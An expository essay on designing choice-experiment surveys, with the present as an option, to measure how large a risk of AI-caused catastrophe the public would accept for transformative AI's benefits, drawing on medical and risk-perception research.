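# Measuring how much catastrophe risk the public would accept for transformative AI: choice experiments with a status-quo option

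## What the method measures

A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options that share the same list of features but differ in the details. Marketing researchers, health economists and political scientists use such surveys to learn how much of one thing people will give up for another. In principle, the surveys can also measure how large a chance of catastrophe the public would accept in exchange for the possible benefits of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Respondents choose between the world as it is and a future with transformative AI, in which some things are better, some are worse, and disaster has a stated probability. Researchers can vary that probability from question to question to look for the level at which people stop preferring the AI future. That level is their risk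 tolerance, the highest risk they would accept in return for the stated benefits.

### Belief, worry and acceptance

Surveys about AI risk often measure perceived risk, or how probable people think a disaster is, rather than how much risk they would accept. For example, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 15%. That answer is a forecast, and it doesn't show whether the person giving it would accept a 15% risk in return for the benefits of AI.

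Worry is different again. In the same poll, about 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or less about AI's negative effects on daily life, but someone can be calm about daily life while expecting a catastrophe later in the century. A poll of American registered voters shows a clearer contrast. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that a quarter of them thought human extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That low ranking does not necessarily mean they weren't worried, since they may see nothing that politicians could do about the problem.

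Risk tolerance concerns how much risk a person will accept in exchange for a benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, describe risk taking as depending on how much benefit a person sees, how much risk they see, and how heavily they weigh the risk against the benefit. Two people who agree about the size of a risk can therefore still disagree about whether to accept it.

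Fox-Glassman and Weber's own data show how much perceived and accepted risk can differ. They had 75 Americans judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants who rated risk put handguns at the top, with an average score of 77 on a scale that gave the least risky item a 10. Yet when asked how much safer each item would have to become, their average answer for handguns was that the present level was acceptable. Motor vehicles scored only 50, but the same people wanted them nearly eight times safer. The results for single items call for caution, because only 33 people rated the risks, and they also wanted skiing to be twelve times safer, which is hard to take at face value. But across all 30 items, there was also no significant correlation between how risky people thought an item was and how much they wanted its risk reduced.

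Asking about benefits as well as risks helps, but ratings alone do not show how much risk people would accept. Respondents in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, rated the benefits and risks of AI on separate scales, because a person can think AI both very useful and very dangerous. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) asked respondents which was greater, and 64% chose the risks. Some of them might answer differently if the risk were half as large, but their answers do not show how many. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) measures acceptance separately from how severe people think the risks are, but it also uses a rating scale.

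Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to measuring a trade-off. They had 1,100 Germans rate statements about what AI might do. Across the 71 statements, perceived benefit and perceived risk together accounted for almost all the variation in how positively people judged them, with benefit weighing somewhat more. But the ratings are on a six-point scale, and nobody can convert them into a probability of catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI developers' safety policies, recommends that developers express their risk tolerance as a given percentage chance of a given amount of harm. The public's tolerance would need to be expressed in the same form to be compared with such a limit.

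A choice experiment states the risk in the question, so the respondent's own forecast is not supposed to affect the answer. This matters because forecasts vary widely and can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment given by 89 self-selected attendees rose from 50% to 70% over one event at Harvard. With a stated risk, people who expect disaster and people who expect none can all consider what they would choose if the chance were 2%. Researchers have to test whether respondents really set their own forecasts aside.

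### One question, taken apart

A simple version of the question might look like this.

| | The present | A future with transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income | As now | Doubled |
| Disease | As now | Cures for most serious diseases |
| Jobs | As now | Fewer |
| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | None | 2% |

The respondent picks one column. Each row is an attribute, a feature on which the options can differ, and each entry is a level, the value that the attribute takes in this question. The left-hand column is the status-quo option, which is available in every question. The simple version leaves out the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe without transformative AI, from existing dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

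Respondents can't obtain the outcome in either column, so the answer gives a stated preference, which researchers infer from a response to a hypothetical question rather than from the person's actions.

Someone who picks the AI future at a 2% risk of catastrophe would accept at least 2% for those benefits, and perhaps much more. So the researcher asks again, keeping the income, cures and job losses the same but changing the risk. If the person still picks the AI future at 3% but switches to the present at 5%, they would find the two options equally good at some risk between 3% and 5%. This is the indifference point, and the catastrophe probability there is the maximum acceptable risk.

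With many respondents, the same logic applies to the share who choose the AI future. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% choose it when the risk is 0.1%, 60% at 1%, 55% at 2%, 42% at 5% and 15% at 20%. The share falls to one half at a risk of around 3%. If people differ in their tolerance, 3% is the median person's limit, and nearly half the public would still refuse at a slightly lower risk. Some people will have no crossing point in the range. Those who would reject the AI future even at zero risk, perhaps because of its effect on jobs, find no positive risk acceptable. For those who would accept it at 20%, the researcher learns only that their limit is higher.

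The 3% applies only to one bargain. The crossing point should be higher if income triples instead of doubling, and lower if the bargain doesn't include the cures. Researchers therefore also vary the other attributes, in combinations that let them separate the effect of each. They show respondents only a selection because, as *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) explains, the number of possible combinations multiplies with every attribute. Four attributes with four levels each make 256 possible futures. Researchers can use the answers to a well-chosen subset to estimate how much weight people place on each attribute, then calculate the crossing point for bargains no respondent saw.

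### Why the present has to be one of the options

Showing people two AI futures and asking which they prefer does not work for measuring risk tolerance, although many choice experiments compare products this way.

One respondent might accept a 10% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a doubled income, while another would refuse any AI future, however safe. If both had to choose between an AI future with doubled income and a 2% risk and one with tripled income and a 4% risk, both may well pick the tripled income, provided they think the extra money is worth two more percentage points of risk. They would keep giving the same answers however many such questions they were asked, even though only the first respondent would prefer these futures to the present.

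Choices between two AI futures show how much additional risk people would accept for a given increase in income once AI has arrived. Knowing this tradeoff is useful to someone deciding which AI future to aim for. The choices don't show whether people would prefer either future to the present, because whatever they like or dislike about leaving the present applies equally to both options and cancels out. Setting the risk in one future to zero doesn't solve this, since respondents then compare a dangerous AI future with a safe one and the present is still not an option.

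People may value the present differently from an AI future described as having today's income, diseases and jobs and no risk. They may distrust the companies that would build the AI or be attached to the life they know, and some will hope for benefits that the list of attributes omits. The status-quo constant is the part of their preference for or against leaving the present that the attributes do not explain. Researchers can measure it only if they include the actual present among the options, and a large constant can substantially change the maximum acceptable risk.

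### Choosing with some unpredictability

People do not switch at one exact percentage, and the same person may answer the same question differently an hour later. The analysis of these surveys is based on random utility theory, which allows for this variation. Utility is how much a person values an option overall. The theory holds that people choose the option they value more, but that the researcher can predict only part of this value from the option's attributes. The rest reflects inattention, passing moods and good reasons that the survey does not record. For example, a respondent whose child is seriously ill will value cures more than the researcher would predict.

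When one option is far better than the other on the predictable part, the unpredictable part seldom changes the choice, so nearly everyone with similar preferences chooses alike. When the two are close, small influences can change the choice, and people split, evenly at the point of exact indifference. The share who choose the AI future therefore falls gradually as the risk rises, and the halfway mark is the natural place to look for the indifference point.

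An even split between transformative AI and the status quo doesn't by itself show that respondents are indifferent at that level of risk, because people who click at random also split fifty-fifty, whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. Researchers can identify an indifference point only if the share choosing AI falls as the risk rises, from well above half at lower risks to well below half at higher ones.

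### Where the method came from

In economics, the idea that consumers want goods for their characteristics goes back to Kelvin Lancaster, who proposed it in 1966. In this view, a car is a bundle of speed, comfort, safety and cost. If the value of a bundle comes from its parts, people can judge a new combination without having lived with it, so it is reasonable to ask them about options that do not exist. This seems fair for a doubled income, but it is a considerable stretch for a chance of global catastrophe, since nobody has experience of that part either.

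Psychologists had been describing choice as comparison with random error since the 1920s. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden turned this idea into a statistical model that economists could fit to real decisions, such as whether San Francisco area commuters would drive or take a new rail line. He shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for this work. In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth applied the model to choices between invented options whose attributes the researchers had deliberately varied. Marketing researchers had a related technique, conjoint analysis, in which people originally rated complete product descriptions. Brauner recounts that the field gradually moved from ratings to choices, partly because choosing is closer to what people do when they buy something.

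The use of such methods to study danger has a separate history, which begins with a dispute over how to find out what risk a society accepts. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so records of accidental deaths and economic benefits should show where the balance lies. Economists call this approach of inferring preferences from behaviour revealed preference. Starr found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk seemed to grow roughly with the cube of the benefit.

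Otway and Cohen (1975) reexamined Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and got different results. Starr had compared miners' accident rates with their whole wage, although most of a wage pays for work rather than danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour for the work, the third-power relationship became nearly linear. They found a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities in general and about 6 for involuntary ones, though the second figure came from three data points. They also showed that single assumptions could change the results greatly. For example, Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while an equally defensible method gave about $100. More broadly, they objected that records contain actual risks, whereas people decide based on the risks they perceive, and that past choices may not hold for a changed society.

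The difficulty is more basic for transformative AI because there is no record. Trial and error is also a poor way to find out how much risk is acceptable when a catastrophe might leave nobody to correct the error.

In their 1978 paper "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked people directly what risks they would accept, an approach known as expressed preference. The participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities that Fox-Glassman and Weber reused in 2013. For each activity, they said that the risk was acceptable, or how many times safer it should be, or how many times riskier it could be. In half of their judgements, participants said the activity should be safer. They accepted more risk from activities they saw as more beneficial, but the correlation was only moderate (0.42 and 0.31 in the two halves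 of the sample). Fischhoff and colleagues also found that the expected number of deaths explained only part of how participants viewed risks. Participants also distinguished risks they dreaded, and risks that were new or poorly understood, from familiar ones.

When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise, the ranking of perceived risks had hardly changed in 35 years, but the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Their sample was small and quite unlike the first one, so this is weak evidence that Americans had stopped trading risk against benefit. The format may also be partly responsible. Participants had to name a multiplier, which the researchers told them was difficult if not impossible, and had to supply the benefits from their own knowledge of cars, X-rays or vaccines. Nobody has comparable knowledge of transformative AI, so a choice experiment has to describe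 both the benefits and the danger in the question.

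## Choosing how to ask

Health researchers have tried most of the ways to find out what risk people would accept, because patients often face treatments that could help them greatly or kill them. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, the plan for a study of haemophilia patients, notes that there is still little guidance on which format to use when, and then chooses among nine candidates. For transformative AI, the main differences between formats are how much of the weighing respondents must do unaided and whether the present situation is one of the options they weigh.

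### Asking for a number

The simplest format is to describe a future with transformative AI and ask people for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept to get it. This takes one question and almost no statistics. Doctors answered similar questions about treatments for inflammatory bowel disease in the survey *Risk-Benefit of IBD Drugs*. About half would accept a yearly infection risk below 5%, while a fifth wanted it below 1%. About half would accept a cancer risk below 1% over five years, and almost a quarter would accept none.

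Doctors who prescribe these drugs know roughly how often the side effects occur, so they may already have a limit in mind. A direct question relies on every respondent having one. Someone who has never thought about trading catastrophe against cures would have to imagine the bargain at several levels of risk and find the level at which they were indifferent, and many would probably give a round number instead. The direct question is more useful at the end of a series of yes-or-no questions, for people who have accepted every risk offered, because their limit is still unknown.

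### Asking for a payment

In contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay for a change. In the yes-or-no form, respondents can either pay a stated price to reduce a risk or do nothing and keep the present risk. For example, *Measuring the harm of sugar sweetened beverages and internalities associated with it* offered people a hypothetical pill that would reduce three health risks for a one-time cost. Researchers vary the price and the size of the reduction to estimate how much people would pay for a given reduction in risk.

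Converting a payment into an acceptable risk requires assuming a rate of exchange between money and risk. Suppose someone would pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At the same rate, $50,000 would compensate them for a 1% chance. But the rate may not hold for a risk a hundred times larger, and people also demand more to give up safety than they would pay to gain it. A 2014 review by Tunçel and Hammitt, as reported by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), found that people asked on average for 5.1 times as much to give up health and safety as they would pay for them, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary private goods. If the 5.1 ratio applied here, $50,000 would compensate for only about a 0.2% chance of dying.

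People would have to give up safety to have transformative AI, so a survey about paying for safety would probably overstate how much risk they would accept. Contingent valuation is the better method for estimating how much the public would spend on precautions that make AI less dangerous.

### The standard gamble

The closest precedent for the AI question is the standard gamble, which health economists use to measure how bad an illness is. The respondent imagines having a condition, such as severe back pain, for the rest of their life. They can keep it, or take a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. The interviewer changes the chance of death until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that chance is 10%, life with back pain gets a value of 0.9, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0.

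The 0.9 comes from expected utility theory, in which a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. A gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0 is therefore worth 0.9, and so is a condition exactly as good as the gamble. The health economist wants this value, while someone studying risk tolerance wants the 10% risk.

In the AI version, the present replaces the back pain, the good AI future replaces full health, and catastrophe replaces death. A person who is indifferent at a 3% risk values the present at 0.97. For this person, the fall from the present to catastrophe is about 32 times as large as the rise from the present to the good future. Someone can therefore have a low tolerance because they find catastrophe especially terrible, or because they are content with life as it is and have little to gain, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between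 these reasons.

The standard gamble compares a risky option with a certain one, and people seem to give certainty extra weight. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes Maurice Allais's demonstration of this. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But if they start with only an 11% chance of $1 million, most would swap it for a 10% chance of $5 million. The gamble in the first choice involves the same swap, with the other 89% chance of $1 million unchanged, so expected utility theory cannot explain why people refuse it there and accept it in the second. Similarly, respondents may accept less added risk from AI if the survey describes the present as perfectly safe than if it mentions the baseline risk.

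The standard gamble works well when the researcher can describe the stakes as one good outcome and one terrible one. It works less well when the good outcome includes losses, such as fewer jobs, and people disagree about how much those losses matter.

### A one-in-a-billion pill

All of this assumes that people have an indifference point. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports an experiment that casts doubt on this. In February 1998, members of a French research centre in quantitative economics received an email asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. Anyone who swallowed one and survived would get a million francs, tax-free. (The paper gives this as $220,000 in one place, but its own 1998 exchange rate makes it about $170,000.) Of the 64 people who replied, 33 said they would not take a pill.

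Chanel and Chichilnisky then apply expected utility theory in what they admit is a crude way. A person who would not accept a one-in-a-billion chance of death for a million francs must value their life at more than a billion times that amount. This is over €152 trillion, or about seven times the world's annual output at the time. The estimates they cite from other research range from $1.7 million to $7 million. The participants are unlikely to have misunderstood the small numbers, because 84% of them had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

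When the researchers asked again in 2009, 77 of 120 people refused. Of the 57 who answered both times, twelve had switched from yes to no and three from no to yes. Nine of these fifteen had had a child in the meantime. One person who now refused explained that they were married with twins, "fully happy and I want nothing more". This person had little to gain, so expected utility theory can easily account for the refusal. Another switched to accepting the pill after noticing that they took much bigger risks in everyday life for much less.

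Part of the paradox comes from the crude calculation, which treats every extra franc as equally valuable. In *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018) show that a sufficiently risk-averse person could value their life at a few million dollars and still refuse. But they also report that some participants would not take a pill no matter how small the chance of death. Risk aversion can't explain this. Under expected utility theory, everyone must accept once the chance of death is small enough, because the gamble is then almost the same as receiving the money for nothing.

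Chichilnisky's alternative theory adds a second term to expected utility, which gives the worst outcome a fixed weight however improbable it is. In Blasco and Chichilnisky's example, with a life worth $3 million, anyone who gives this term more than about 7% of the total weight will never take the pill. The theory fits the refusals, but that doesn't show that fear of rare disasters caused them. Some people may find it distasteful to swallow possible poison for money, and nobody loses real money by refusing a hypothetical fortune.

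A survey about AI should find out who refuses at any risk and why. Some respondents will reject even a perfectly safe AI future. Someone who accepts that future at zero risk but refuses it at one in a million may be unwilling to accept any risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. A statistical model that assumes people steadily trade risk against benefits can estimate a positive acceptable risk for both kinds of respondent, even though neither would accept it.

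### Raising the risk until the answer changes

The threshold technique uses a short series of choices to find each person's limit. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, participants imagined that they had joint pain and that tests gave them a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. They could do nothing, or take a preventive treatment that would reduce the chance to 20% but might have side effects. If they chose the treatment, the researchers raised one of its risks and asked again. If they declined, the researchers lowered that risk and asked again. The benefit and the other risks stayed the same.

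For AI, a researcher might first ask people whether they would accept a 2% risk of catastrophe, then ask those who accept about 10%, and then ask those who refuse 10% about 5%. A few questions are enough to find a range for the highest risk each person would accept. The design doesn't need to be complicated, and fewer than a hundred respondents are often enough. The method is well established in medicine. Hauber and Coulter (2019) reviewed 43 studies that used it, and more than half estimated the highest risk patients would accept.

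The drawback is that each series covers a single bargain. The researcher has to run another series, or give different bargains to different people, to learn how the limit changes when income triples or the cures disappear. The starting risk may also influence the answers, because respondents can take it as a hint about what is normal. In medicine, this may do little harm when doctors know the actual risk and the survey starts there. Nobody knows the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a survey that starts at 2% and one that starts at 20% might produce quite different limits. Researchers can at least check for this by giving different people different starting points.

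### Comparing complete options

In a forced-choice conjoint survey, respondents see complete options and have to pick one of them, without being able to decline them all.

Johnson, Özdemir and colleagues (2007), in *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences*, had people with this chronic bowel disease choose between hypothetical treatments. The treatments differed in the severity of daily symptoms, complications, time between flare-ups, use of steroids, and the risk of three dangerous side effects (a rare brain disease, serious infections and lymphoma). To go from severe symptoms to remission, patients would accept an annual risk of 0.69% to 0.81%, depending on the side effect. To go from moderate symptoms to remission, they would accept 0.39% to 0.55%. Patients accepted more risk for a larger benefit, as one would expect if they were weighing the two against each other.

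Choices between treatments can answer this question because severe symptoms are one of the levels, so the survey can use its own levels to describe a sick patient's condition. An AI survey cannot describe the whole of present life this way. Forced choices still suit researchers who only want to compare AI futures, and they yield information even from people who would otherwise always choose the present.

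An AI catastrophe would affect other people too, and a second Crohn's study examined choices made for someone else. Johnson, Ozdemir and colleagues (2009), in *Are adult patients more tolerant of treatment risks than parents*, compared 345 adult patients with 150 parents of young patients. The parents were about as willing to accept risks for their children as the adults were for themselves. But these children were ill and stood to benefit from the treatment, which may not be true of everyone an AI catastrophe would harm.

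The best-known medical example is a survey that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) helped to develop. *Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) describes how 540 American adults who were or had been obese judged hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, side-effect risks, the surgery required and dietary restrictions. The researchers used the answers to build a spreadsheet tool that calculates the weight loss people would require for a given risk, or the highest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death in return for losing about 10% of their body weight for five years.

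In January 2015, the FDA relied partly on the survey when it approved Maestro, an obesity device that had missed the goals of its main trial, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, from RTI, the research institute that worked on the survey, calls this the first FDA approval to take such evidence into account. The FDA could act on the preferences of the more risk-tolerant patients because other patients could refuse the device. People who reject transformative AI would have no such choice, so a regulator would need to know how risk tolerance is distributed across the whole public.

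A choice experiment with a status-quo option is as flexible as a conjoint survey and also offers the present situation as an option in every question. But researchers have to calculate the risk limit indirectly, which requires more respondents, a careful design and more assumptions. They also have to decide whose preferences the limit represents. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a study of people with the blood cancer multiple myeloma, reports that patients would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from treatment in exchange for two more years without a relapse. This figure covers only patients who traded risk against benefit, not those who mainly tried to minimise the risk of death or those whose answers showed no usable pattern. Such a restriction would be hard to defend in a survey meant to represent the public, where some people's refusal to trade may be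 the most important finding.

Calculating the limit for one risk at a time can also mislead. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that the usual estimate holds all other risks fixed, although patients have to accept the risks together. People who would accept either a 3% risk of catastrophe or a 20% risk of mass unemployment might not accept both.

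### Asking the same people in two formats

If the formats measure the same thing, they should give similar limits for the same people. *Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 982 members of the British public, using the scenario about preventing rheumatoid arthritis. Everyone completed a threshold exercise and a choice experiment with 15 questions, each offering a choice between two treatments and no treatment. The table shows how much added risk people would accept to reduce their chance of the disease by 40 percentage points.

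| Risk of treatment | Highest level shown in the choice experiment | Limit from the choice experiment | Limit from the threshold technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild side effects | 10% | 50.8 points | 18.1 points |
| Serious infection | 5% | 14.0 points | 10.2 points |
| Serious side effects | 0.1% | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |

The results agree within their margins of error for the two serious risks but are far apart for mild side effects. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that people give a minor risk little weight when they have to compare it with more important features, but give it more attention when it is the only thing that changes. If so, the limit for catastrophe might depend less on the format than the limit for a modest loss of jobs does.

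But the agreement depends on modelling assumptions. All three limits from the choice experiment are above the highest risk its questions contained, and the one for serious side effects is twelve times as high. To estimate these limits, the researchers had to assume that people's dislike of risk keeps growing at the same rate beyond the levels shown. The agreement on serious infection also disappeared under some other reasonable ways of modelling the choices.

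The results for people who refused all risk are more worrying for a survey about AI. In the choice experiment, 47 people chose no treatment every time. In the threshold exercise, 27 would accept no risk, but only 12 of them were among the 47. Whether people refuse every risk may therefore depend partly on how researchers ask. Refusals were also much rarer than in the pill experiment, where more than half turned down a far smaller risk of death. In the arthritis survey, researchers told people they would probably fall ill if they did nothing, whereas the economists could refuse the pill and carry on as before. Answers to an AI survey could similarly depend on how good or bad the status quo looks.

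Sutphin, Wallace and Reed (2026), in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, compared a choice experiment with the threshold technique among 249 patients with narrowed leg arteries. Both measured how much additional risk of dying within five years, above a baseline of 8%, patients would accept for a device that made repeat procedures less likely. The averages were almost identical, at 13.0 percentage points in the choice experiment and 13.8 with the threshold technique. But for 48.2% of patients, the two individual limits differed by more than two points. Some of this difference is probably noise, since a choice experiment gives only a rough estimate for any one person. Still, the result suggests that researchers can be more confident in an average than in a claim about which people would accept a given risk.

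Different formats can also produce different average results. *An Empirical Comparison of Discrete Choice Experiment and Best Worst Scaling* compared a choice experiment, in which people chose between hip operations, with a format in which people picked out the best and worst features. The 429 respondents gave the features similar importance in both formats, but the choice experiment produced a higher estimate of the acceptable risk of needing another operation in five of six scenarios.

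For transformative AI, a choice experiment with a status-quo option seems the best main format, because the benefits and losses are uncertain and researchers need to see how the highest risk people would accept changes with them. If a government wanted the public's answer to one fixed bargain, the threshold technique would be cheaper and easier to interpret. A survey can also include both, with a short threshold series on one of the bargains as a check. The order of the two formats should vary between respondents, since Sutphin and colleagues found that it affected the results. The catastrophe risks in the choice questions should go high enough that most people who would accept some risk eventually refuse, so that researchers can estimate the limit without extrapolating beyond the risks they asked about.

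## Writing the scenarios and the choice questions

Researchers have to define catastrophe and the status quo before they write any questions, because different definitions can produce different risk limits from people with identical views.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of possible AI harms on a scale where a financial loss became catastrophic at $100 billion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a loss of $100 billion, or 50 deaths, counts only as a "major harm event". A catastrophe there means that more than 10% of people alive die within five years, which is over 800 million deaths. Someone could reasonably accept a 5% chance of the first kind of catastrophe but refuse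 the same chance of the second.

Extinction is easier to define, but the scenario needs to include a date for it. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will inevitably go extinct at some time.

Permanent loss of control over AI is harder to describe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers to estimate the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a single outcome. That may be adequate for a forecast, but in a choice experiment one respondent might imagine everyone dead and another a comfortable life under AI systems that nobody can overrule. People might accept very different risks of these two outcomes, and the researcher wouldn't know which one each respondent had in mind.

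The distinction between mass death and extinction matters less to most of the public than to many philosophers. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because survivors could rebuild but extinction would end humanity's whole future. The table shows how many participants agreed with him.

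| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) |
| Catastrophe causes sterility, not death | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | Not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) |

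The researchers also asked people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of the 28 who got no further information and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 agreed with Parfit. People who design surveys about AI catastrophe may well agree with him too, but they shouldn't assume that their respondents do.

For the majority who disagreed with Parfit, extinction is less than twice as bad as the death of 80% of humanity. Under expected utility theory, someone in this majority who would accept up to a 4% risk of the smaller catastrophe should accept at least about a 2% risk of extinction for the same benefits. So for most people, defining catastrophe as extinction rather than the death of 80% of humanity should lower the highest risk they would accept by less than half.

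A few sentences about the long-term future changed many people's judgements. In an AI survey, the future at stake is the one humanity would have had without transformative AI. If researchers describe that future as long and happy, respondents have more to lose from extinction and will probably accept less risk. Researchers should therefore describe the long-term prospects of both options or of neither.

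Some people do not regard extinction as bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good or bad. About 27% said neither, and 7% said it would be good. Some of these people might still reject a risk of extinction because they don't want to die themselves. A follow-up question would help researchers interpret very high limits. Coleman and colleagues also found that roughly half the participants imagined a sudden extinction and half a gradual one, and that participants thought a painful extinction would be worse. The description should therefore say how quickly people die.

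Respondents may also want to know how AI could cause such a disaster. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in a survey about extinction because it specified no mechanism. He also found it unclear what the AI in the scenarios could do and when. In a choice experiment, respondents who can't imagine how AI could kill millions may treat any stated risk as zero. One sentence with examples, such as an engineered disease or an attack on food and power supplies, would probably help. A longer story about one route to disaster might lead people to judge only that route.

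It seems best to randomly assign each respondent one definition of catastrophe and use it throughout. One group could consider a catastrophe that kills one in ten people within five years, after which the survivors rebuild, and the other could consider extinction. Forecasters already ask about the two separately, as the economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Their catastrophe question is about the death of at least 10% of humanity, which includes everything up to extinction. In a choice question, "at least" would leave respondents to guess the size of the disaster, so "one in ten" is better, even though it doesn't match the forecasts exactly.

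Showing both definitions to the same person could distort the answers. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among people who had first considered the death of everyone in a city of one million, the median was 9.5%.

### Listing benefits and losses once

The main benefits are higher incomes and better health. For the losses, researchers can start with what people already worry about. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, finds that unemployment is one of the most prominent risks the public sees in AI. Inequality and loss of human control over AI should also be included, because they could determine whether people think a richer world is worth having.

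The list of attributes has to be short. Brauner's survey software allows at most six, because with more, respondents tire quickly and the researcher needs many more respondents. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a choice experiment to measure how much 829 people in four countries valued 11 ethical principles for AI (*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*). The largest group, 47% of participants, whom they call ethically disengaged, showed no specific preference for any principle except responsibility. Some of these people may not care about the other principles, but with so many attributes it is hard to rule out that they had stopped reading closely.

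Overlapping attributes can lead respondents to count the same benefit twice. Suppose one attribute is faster scientific progress and another is cures for serious diseases. Someone who values scientific progress because it produces cures would count the cures under both attributes, and the AI future would seem better than it is. To avoid this, researchers should list outcomes that people value for their own sake and leave out the causes of those outcomes.

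Work and income overlap too. Someone who reads that there will be fewer jobs may assume that they will lose their own wages, even if another row shows their income doubling. Researchers can give household income after tax and government support, and add that it does not depend on having a job. The row about work then covers only what else people would miss about working, such as having a purpose or colleagues. Human control can have its own row if the catastrophe is mass death, but the two overlap if the catastrophe is a loss of control.

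A list that follows these rules might look like this.

| Attribute | Levels in an AI future |
|---|---|
| Your household's income, after tax and state support | Same as today, 1.5 times, 2 times, 3 times |
| Health | As today, cures for half of today's fatal diseases, cures for nearly all |
| Paid work | Available to nearly everyone who wants it, to half, to one in ten |
| Gap between rich and poor | Smaller, as today, larger |
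| Major decisions | People can overrule AI systems, people cannot |
| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | 0, 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% |

Some combinations will seem absurd to respondents, such as AI systems that nobody can overrule but that have no chance of causing a catastrophe. Researchers can exclude the most absurd ones. If they exclude too many, control and risk will nearly always change together, and the answers won't show whether respondents cared about control or risk.

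### When it happens, and to whom

A percentage risk means little without a time period. The 395 Americans in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* gave median estimates of 1% for human extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. A survey about risk tolerance should also specify how long the danger lasts, because a respondent who accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2050 may assume that the world will be safe afterwards. If the same yearly danger continued to the end of the century, the total risk would be about 15%.

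The year 2050 is a reasonable end point, because most adults can imagine their own or their children's lives up to then. The benefits should arrive in the same period as the danger. If the danger starts in 2030 and the cures come in 2045, many older respondents would face the risk with little chance of benefiting, and their refusals would partly reflect their age.

Respondents also have to understand that the risk is of a single event that affects the whole world. A 2% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 2% of the population give each person the same chance of dying, but people may judge them very differently. If the catastrophe kills one in ten people, a 5% chance of it gives each person only a 0.5% chance of dying in it. The question should state both the 5% and the 0.5%. It should also ask which future the respondent would choose for the world, since nobody could opt out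 of either one.

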